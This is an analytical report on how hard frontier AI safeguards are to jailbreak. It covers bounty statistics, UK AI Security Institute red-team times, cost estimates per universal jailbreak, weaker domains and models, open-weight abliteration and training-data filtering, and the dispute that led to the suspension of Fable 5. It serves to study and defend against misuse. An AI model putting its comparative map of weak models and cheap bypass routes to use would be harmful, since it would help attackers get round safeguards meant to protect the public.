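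The old rate comes from a single discovery, so its 95% interval is very wide, from one universal jailbreak per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. The new safeguards may well be much stronger than the old ones, but a thousand hours of testing is too little to show it. Results from Anthropic's automated attacker do suggest that the new safeguards are stronger than those on Opus 4.8.

### Why the real uncertainty is larger

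These calculations treat every hour of testing as equal, but some testers are much more skilled than others. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 hours came from experts who find a universal jailbreak every 100 hours on average, and the rest came from people who never would. The test would find nothing 82% of the time, yet one of those experts working full time would find a jailbreak in about two and a half weeks on average. In a real case, experts broke the third classifier design after participants in its bounty had failed to. Anthropic itself expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", far less than 1,000 hours might suggest.

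The rate of discovery also isn't constant, because people learn. If participants in the demonstration had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance that all four would finish in the last two would be under 1%. The prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may explain some of the delay, since they could have drawn in more effort. But the delay would also be expected if people need several days to understand a system before they can break it. Participants in the demonstration averaged about 11 hours, while the tester who fully broke the exchange classifier worked for 100. Many people working for ten hours each may therefore never find a jailbreak that one person would find in 100 hours.

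Money affects both how hard people try and whether they report what they find. The $55,000 that Anthropic paid for the demonstration comes to about $15 per hour of participants' time, and the 2024 test paid about $20 per hour. That is low pay for skilled security work, and most participants earned nothing. Many people evidently took part for other reasons, since the demonstration began without a prize. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak might prefer to sell it, publish it for the reputation or keep it for their own use. A tester who keeps a discovery secret looks the same in the results as one who failed. The 2024 rewards also gave testers little reason to improve an attack once its answers were half as detailed as those of an unrestricted model.

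Bans have the opposite effect, because bounty testers can keep going after many blocks that might get an ordinary user banned. In this respect, a bounty without a winner is more reassuring than the hours alone suggest. The limits on automation and on going back after a block make the Fable 5 hours less reassuring, since some real attackers could do both. So 1,000 hours in that contest aren't directly comparable to 1,000 hours in the demonstration.

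The result also depends on what counts as success. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's 2024 test sought only a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The nine reports that obtained answers to more than six of the ten questions support this objection, although weaknesses in the grading make them less alarming than they look. In the demonstration, counting everyone who got the model to answer all eight questions would raise the number of successes from one to four, or one per 925 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour test would have no successes 34% of the time, so that outcome would be somewhat better evidence of improvement, though still not strong.

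Partial successes are also more useful for measuring progress, because there are more of them. The four bounties in *Constitutional Classifiers++* produced only five attacks that got every question answered, but 21 high-risk vulnerabilities. Those 21 were enough to detect a difference between the oldest design and its successors. Anthropic could make future bounties more informative by reporting how many tasks each attack unlocked, how long it took to find, and how many hours the unsuccessful participants worked.

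## How much longer do experts now need to find a universal jailbreak?

Bounty results depend heavily on who takes part. The UK's AI Security Institute has its own expert red teamers, who attack systems from several companies and record how long they need. It published a comparison of two unnamed systems in December 2025, and companies have since reported some of its results on named models.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

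In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on biological misuse, experts took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The ten minutes cover only finding and applying a public attack, while the second system required a new one. The expert didn't need a new attack on the first system, so nobody knows how long one would have taken. In February 2024, the institute said that its more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. Seven hours is three or four times as long, although the systems and criteria were different.

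The effect of the change therefore depends on the attacker's skill. Someone who can only copy public attacks could have broken the first system in minutes but might have failed to break the second. A skilled attacker would have needed longer to break the second system, but could still have done it within a working day. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack.

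The institute had also broken every other system it had tested by then, so the time its testers took is a better measure of a system's resistance than whether they eventually succeeded.

### Why 40 times is not a growth rate

If expert effort grew 40-fold every six months, a system released six months after the second one would take about 280 hours to break, and one released a year after the second would take about 11,200 hours. The institute's 2026 results are far from those figures.

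The ratio depends heavily on the ten minutes the expert took to find the public attack. If the expert had taken twenty, the ratio would have been about 21 instead of 42, with no change to either system's safeguards.

Luck also affects how long a search takes. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, and that two systems are equally hard to break. The chance that the second search takes at least r times as long as the first is then

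P = 1 / (1 + r)

For r = 42, this is about 2.3%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But the true ratio is very uncertain. Under the same assumptions, its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600.

The institute offered the two systems as an example of significant progress, but this calculation also assumes that it picked them before it knew the results. It found that some very recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. A different pair could therefore have shown no progress, or even a decline.

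### The institute's results on named models

The first of these results concerns GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

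In June 2026, Anthropic published the institute's interim findings on Claude Fable 5. Within a few hours of getting access, the testers had a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agent tasks, where the model sometimes completed several harmful steps. They could not yet make the model complete long tasks reliably, and were still modifying the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

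Long tasks give safeguards more chances to detect an attack. For example, if a classifier has an independent 1% chance of catching a disguised attack at each step, the attack will get through one step 99% of the time but 200 steps only about 13% of the time. A jailbreak that works almost perfectly on questions can therefore fail on most long tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July. The institute tested its safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix what the testers found in each. The testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of these let the model complete long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and didn't appear to make it less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

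| Published | System | Subject | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak using a public weakness |
| December 2025 | Unnamed, six months newer | Biology | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak using a new attack |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including agent tasks |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of agent tasks |
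| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some covering long tasks |

### Do these times form a trend?

The table shows a large jump between the first two systems and no clear increase after that. The tests changed along with the systems, so we can't conclude from this that safeguards stopped improving.

A simple formula shows the problem. Let D be the number of hours that a standard tester with standard access would need to break a system, and let s be the actual team's speed compared with that tester. The time the team takes is then

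T = D / s

Suppose OpenAI's changes between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 made the safeguards three times as hard to break (tripling D), and practice and better information also tripled s. The institute would still have needed about six hours.

Testers at the institute (AISI) probably got faster. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The testers had also worked on GPT-5.5's safeguards shortly before they attacked GPT-5.6's, which have a similar two-stage design.

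The technique doesn't work quickly for everyone. Trajectory Labs spent five days trying this published attack on safeguards like Fable 5's and didn't find a universal jailbreak, though its testers got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on agent tasks. Either these safeguards resist the technique better than earlier ones did, or the technique works best when its inventors use it.

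The time needed also depends on how much access the testers have. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the institute read the reasoning of the model that checks for dangerous content, see the exact wording of its rules and watch the classifiers' decisions in real time. An ordinary attacker sees only whether the system blocked the answer, and would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks. But an attacker who steals or guesses some of this information would be slowed less than the company might expect.

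The subject also changed, from biology in 2025 to cybersecurity in all three results from 2026. Biology was one of the best-defended subjects in 2025, and the institute often found the same systems much easier to jailbreak on other subjects. If cyber safeguards now take as long to break as the best biology safeguards did in 2025, that could be real progress.

OpenAI did not say how long testers spent trying to jailbreak GPT-5.5 in biology, so this result can't extend the comparison between ten minutes and seven hours. It found that persistent experts could get the model itself to give harmful answers, but that the separate safety classifier recognised the most important jailbreaks. The final safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks that the testers had found and verified.

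Even the unit of time varies. The six hours for GPT-5.5 are hours of expert work, whereas the times for Fable 5 are measured from when the testers got access. Two days of access could mean 16 hours of work for one person or 80 for a team of five.

The institute warned against using the times for Fable 5 to compare models. Its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks, so some of the delay may have come from building tools. The table therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 was harder to break than GPT-5.6, although it may have been.

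### What repeated fixes reveal

Testing in rounds could provide better evidence than comparing different models, because the company fixes one set of weaknesses before the testers look for the next. Suppose that a system has N separate weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and that the company fixes each one as soon as testers report it. After k fixes, the expected time to find the next weakness, compared with the first, is

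N / (N − k)

If there are six weaknesses and each is fixed once found, the last takes six times as long to find as the first. If there are a hundred, the sixth takes only about 5% longer than the first. A steeper rise in search time from round to round would therefore suggest that fewer weaknesses remain.

OpenAI did not report the time for each round on GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot estimate N this way. But the testers succeeded in every round and expected to find more jailbreaks of the same sort. This suggests either that the system had many weaknesses or that the fixes were too narrow to stop close variants of the same attacks.

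The most useful comparison would be to have new teams test both an old system and a new one with the same access, with some teams starting on the old system and others on the new one. This would separate the effect of changes in the safeguards from the effect of changes in the testers.

### Private testers have found less

Companies also hire private red teams, whose results have been more favourable to the safeguards. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month before launch, with much the same inside information as the institute. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before release, but does not say how many universal jailbreaks they found or how long each took to find.

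The next flagship models came out in September 2026. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Claude Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic, the team found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete, working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. If the team's rate had been one universal jailbreak every six hours, the chance of finding none in 74 hours would have been about 1 in 200,000. At 95% confidence, the result rules out a rate above one per 25 hours for this team.

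This makes it likely that Trajectory Labs would have needed much longer to break Fable 5.1 than the institute needed to break GPT-5.5. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model's safeguards, because the two teams may differ in skill and Trajectory Labs was trying to reproduce working exploits, which is harder than getting answers to questions.

Trajectory Labs reported eleven possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted security work and that the other ten relied on splitting a task into requests that its rules allow. In four of those ten, the testers got a working exploit, but only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If it is wrong, an attacker could gain something from Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak.

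Two more tests of Fable 5.1 favoured the safeguards. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use subjects, and obtained useful information on only two, both dual-use.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again hired four private organisations and told them which safeguards had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, which required it to unlock prohibited behaviour without making the model much less capable. The testers may still have found less severe jailbreaks, and OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they worked.

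OpenAI's own searchers, who could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' rules, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. So the private testers' failure to find a serious jailbreak didn't mean that none existed. OpenAI added protections against the jailbreaks its searchers found.

### What happens when the attacker stays the same

Automated attacks avoid some of these problems, since a company can run the same one on several models. Anthropic's automated red teamer completed 73% of its short cyber tasks on Claude Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. In a revised version of the test, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also blocked less of users' harmless security work.

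0DIN reported that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because 0DIN lost access to the model before it had finished testing. OpenAI also reports a large gain against known types of attack, with a refusal rate on its cyber jailbreak tests of 91.5% for Astra, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results are good evidence that safeguards have become much better at stopping a given attacker. But experts respond to such improvements by changing their methods, so the time they need can stay the same while automated test results improve. That may have happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the model's largest version, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, yet the institute's experts still often needed only hours.

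### How much effort do the defenders spend?

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, measured in hours on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. A thousand A100s would take about 29 days to do that much work. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip per hour, the search would have cost about $1 million.

The search combined several methods, including reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from the attempts that succeed. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a test in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software, and reported the share of tasks completed under different conditions.

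| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, on GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after OpenAI improved the safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. Almost all of the drop to 10% therefore came from blocking, which stopped about 88% of the tasks that the jailbroken model could otherwise have completed. The attack was universal in OpenAI's sense, because it worked on different requests without being redesigned, but it unlocked far fewer than half of the tasks.

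The final 0% applies only to that jailbreak. The institute's experts found others that let the model complete long tasks, although OpenAI does not report how often those succeeded. OpenAI's automated search led to a useful repair, but it missed some jailbreaks that a few experts could find in hours. An automated search may be good at improving known kinds of attack, while a person can abandon an approach and try something unrelated.

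At an assumed $300 per hour, the six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,800, less than a five-hundredth of the estimated cost of OpenAI's jailbreak search for GPT-5.6. This comparison overstates the attackers' advantage because it leaves out the years the experts spent learning their trade and the cost of developing their tools. OpenAI also gets more from each success, because it can block an attack for every user at once, while an attacker's new jailbreak may stop working as soon as the company notices it.

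The defenders' total effort is also hard to track over time. For Astra, OpenAI reported an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing. This figure doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6, because it leaves out other parts of the testing and all the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing.

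OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model, and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to discover them. The institute's experts often needed only hours with GPT-5.6, so it did not clearly meet that goal, although they had inside information that ordinary attackers lack.

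## How far does resistance differ between companies, kinds of harm and open models?

Most of the tests so far followed one company's safeguards from one version to the next. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. The first set of attacks was their random sample of 1,000 combinations of known techniques. The second was 500 combinations that an experienced red teamer put together from the same pool, choosing techniques that tend to work in practice. Each of the five domains had 72 requests, and the threshold for a universal jailbreak was again 75%.

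| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model. Of these, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random combinations. Both sets worked best in the same domains, so experience mainly helped the expert exploit weaknesses that a random search would also find. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, resisted both sets too.

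The four models differed much less when Timm and colleagues sent them the 360 harmful requests without a jailbreak, ten times each. Grok 4.5 gave real help at least once on 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Fable 5 on none. When asked to judge the requests, Grok 4.5 either rated them as harmful or blocked them in 359 of the 360 cases, and the other models did so in all of them. Grok and Gemini could therefore recognise these requests as harmful, at least when stated plainly, but jailbreaks still worked on them.

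### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 and $278 figures are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that Timm and colleagues spent about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 (63 × $58) and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 × $278).

An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, though, and some of the 63 may be small variations on one trick. The researchers therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves universal. It multiplies three quantities:

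cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before a success

The attacker keeps the number of attempts low by trying each combination on 8 requests and dropping it if it fails on more than half. Each surviving combination needs about 95 more attempts, or 103 in total, to confirm that it is universal. If 10% of combinations survive, the average combination takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts instead of 103. The last quantity includes a correction for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks.

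| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | None found | None found |

Which domain looks weakest depends on the method used to estimate cost. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. That figure apparently comes from the simple average. In the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search succeeded. The order of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions behind the second estimate.

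Where the search found no universal jailbreak, the researchers could not calculate the average number of combinations an attacker would have to test, so they estimated a minimum. If 1,000 random draws produce no success, then at 95% confidence, at most about 1 in 333 combinations is a universal jailbreak. An attacker would therefore have to test at least about 333 combinations on average, which the researchers estimated would cost $14,200 or more.

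This bound mainly reflects the size of the search. Testing twice as many combinations without a success would have doubled it. The bound is the same for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol and for biology on the two weaker models, so it can't show which of them is hardest to break. It is also a bound on the average, and some attackers would need fewer combinations. If 1 in 333 combinations worked, an attacker who tested 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one.

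The largest limitation is that the search excluded adaptive attacks. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute's experts found one for cyber with six hours of work. That work was worth roughly $1,800, about an eighth of FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break, but much weaker evidence that the other two models were hard to break.

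### Why biology is better defended

Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for SpaceXAI's previous model, Grok 4.3, but none were for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall. A general improvement in the model's behaviour should have helped in more than one domain.

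The most likely explanation is a separate filter. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's service rejected a plain harmful request before the model began to answer. The table shows their results averaged over two sets of requests.

| Domain | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
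| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Google and SpaceXAI rejected most requests in advance only in biology, which was also the only domain where the random search found no universal jailbreak for their models. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern less well, because it resisted every chemical attack even though OpenAI's service rejected almost no chemical requests in advance. Its refusal training or the checks that run while it answers must have stopped the attacks, but the test can't separate their effects.

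Grading errors may have left some universal jailbreaks in biology uncounted, making biology look safer than it was. FAR.AI's automated graders missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that human labellers identified. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, though, because the graders did pass ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

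The UK institute's experts found the same contrast without relying on those graders. Davies reports that they needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. This is some of the clearest evidence that resistance doesn't come mainly from a model's general character. Davies attributes the difference to the company's targeted work on a small set of dangers. That work can include extra refusal training as well as classifiers, so classifiers may not be solely responsible.

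Resistance to biological jailbreaks also differs between companies. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak one company's recent model and about five hours for another's. It attributes such gaps mostly to how much companies spend on building and testing safeguards, and which systems they choose to protect with the best ones. Timm and colleagues similarly point out that Anthropic and OpenAI had each been improving layered safeguards for about a year or more, Anthropic since May 2025 and OpenAI since July 2025.

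### Ordinary kinds of harm

Companies have concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks, but most harmful requests involve other harms, such as fraud, harassment or misinformation. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco tested Anthropic's models on ten broad categories of harm. The attacks reworded each request separately, so the results measure resistance to attacks on individual requests, not to universal jailbreaks. The table gives the success rate of the adaptive search in six of the categories.

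| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Crime and fraud | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Physical safety | 6.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Discrimination and harassment | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Misinformation and politics | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |

Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the jailbreak success rate fell by about 95% in cybersecurity, where Anthropic had just added much stricter safeguards. It rose slightly for discrimination and misinformation. Outside cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety and worse in the other four categories.

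Some of these differences depend on how often a model replied at all. In the main comparison, Opus 4.8 responded to 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to 56%. Among attempts that got a response, the adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. Fable 5's overall advantage over Opus 4.8 in this test therefore came almost entirely from returning more empty responses. An empty response still stops an attacker, but a model that returns more of them may also fail to answer more honest users. The cause of the empty responses is unclear.

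Fable 5.1 was much weaker against persuasion, where the attacker rewords a request once, for example by appealing to authority, and doesn't adapt to the answer. Persuasion worked on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5 and 3.0% for Opus 4.8. The gap remains when the empty responses are excluded. In the psychological manipulation subcategory, the two kinds of attack together succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1.

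Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could explain part of the increase but is unlikely to explain all of it, because a stronger attacker should not have had less success on child safety. Anthropic's tests had found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5 on cyber tasks, and Franco's cybersecurity results broadly agree. A company could report steady resistance in its most closely watched domain while the model became easier to misuse in others.

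### Why open-weight models can't keep added safeguards

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers, monitoring or the threat of a ban. The model keeps its refusal training, but the UK AI Security Institute warns that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded.

Davies's team found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than well-defended closed ones. The institute took about as long to break open-weight models as it did to break closed models from less careful companies. Those closed models still have an advantage, because their makers can improve the safeguards later.

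Versions of open models that don't refuse requests are common and are known as "abliterated" models. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, discusses how terrorists might use them. Safety researchers routinely use such models. Franco used abliterated versions of Alibaba's Qwen as attacking models, and Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek model to write many of their harmful test requests.

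Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026), the model helped with exploit development and offensive cyber operations without any pushback.

### Removing knowledge instead of access

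A developer can instead try to keep an open model from learning dangerous information by filtering it out of the training data. A user who removes the model's refusals would then gain little. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of about 7 billion parameters on data without material about biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. This largely failed, and the filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

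O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering may therefore protect less as models get better at finding such information online.

Filtering is also rarely complete. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. On a test of harmful knowledge, this reduced the models' margin over random guessing by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. For example, if guessing scored 25% and an unfiltered model scored 40%, the filtered model would score 35%.

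Results are more mixed for models that work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary language. In October 2026, UK AISI published an assessment of data filtering in open-weight protein models. Filtering removed the targeted abilities and left others intact, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The developers of some DNA models also filter their data, according to Wei, Siegel and Henderson in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. They describe another study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, which found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the missing knowledge in some cases. It also found signs that the filtered models' internal representations already contained some dangerous information. A model may be able to use related, harmless sequences to work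 out part of what the filter removed.

Filtering is harder still in cybersecurity, where the dangerous ability is closely related to ordinary programming. In October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight successor to K3. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on a test of exploiting real software flaws.

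| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so the removal probably couldn't affect what K3 had already learned. The additional training also greatly improved general coding, and some of that skill would carry over to hacking regardless of what the company left out.

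### What if attackers choose the weakest model?

FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest capable models within reach. In its simplest form, the argument is that the cost of getting help with a task is

cost of the task = lowest cost of jailbreaking any model that can do it

If all four models on the leaderboard can do a task, this cost is at most $58, the figure for Grok 4.5. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to break wouldn't change that. Fixing Grok 4.5 would raise the cost to $278, and also fixing Gemini 3.1 Pro would raise it much further, as long as no open-weight model could do the task.

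Moonshot removed some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to limit misuse, but by its own count an attacker could get more hacking ability from DeepSeek's open model. The removal may have kept Moonshot from making the situation worse, but it couldn't make the best open models less capable.

The simple formula leaves out some of the attacker's difficulties. Trying several companies' models takes time and gives each company a chance to notice the attempts. Some people will give up after a few refusals. The weakest model may also give worse help, and FAR.AI didn't check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate. These difficulties hinder a casual attacker more than an organised group, which can rent computers and run an open model where no company is watching.

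The formula also includes only models that can do the task, so safeguards on the most capable models still matter. In the government institutes' simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes judged that K3 could already attack small, weakly defended businesses if someone directed it and gave it initial network access. Safeguards on American models can do little about attacks at that level, but they can still restrict help with the harder attacks that K3 can't manage.

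That protection is temporary, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach a given level of ability. The UK AI Security Institute argues that the delay is still valuable. It uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it. During that time, defenders can use the capability themselves, and governments can prepare for its misuse.

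In cybersecurity, the institute found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the closed models' safeguards held, defenders would have roughly four to seven months from a closed model's release before attackers could get the same ability from an open one. That is long enough to find and repair many software flaws, though some organisations take longer to install updates. The delay is much less useful against biological threats if the response requires a new vaccine or better hospital equipment.

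The buffer can also end before an open model catches up. Suppose a company releases a well-protected model with a new dangerous ability in January, and an open model gains the same ability in June. Defenders have five months, or only one if a competitor releases an equally capable closed model with weak safeguards in February. An expert who can jailbreak the January model within hours doesn't have to wait at all, although most attackers lack that skill.

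FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that every leading developer could meet with defences already in use elsewhere. In this example, the standard would remove the February problem but wouldn't delay the open model in June.

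## What happens when a bypass is found in a model already in use?

Developers expect people to find jailbreaks in released models, so safety also depends on how quickly a company learns of a jailbreak and blocks it. The best-known example is Claude Fable 5. It had been available for three days in June 2026 when a dispute over a single bypass led Anthropic to shut it down for more than two weeks.

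### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside the less restricted Mythos 5. A company source told Axios that Anthropic had notified the US government of the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. A source cited in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* suggested that the government had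 asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether it had.

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. According to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using the two models, even inside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

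The government cited national security as its reason. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* recounts this and a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. It was unclear what evidence the officials had.

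Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later tested other models on the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

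Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but Amazon and the government had the report and could have repeated the comparison. More fundamentally, the two sides disagreed about what mattered. Anthropic was judging how much the bypass had actually helped, while an administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they were below Mythos's level. If the worry is that safeguards might fail on an unusually capable model, it isn't very reassuring that weaker models can do the one task where the safeguards did fail.

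### Why a narrow bypass says little about a universal one

People find narrow bypasses in strong systems as well as weak ones, so finding one doesn't make a universal jailbreak much more likely. This weakens the government's reason for worry.

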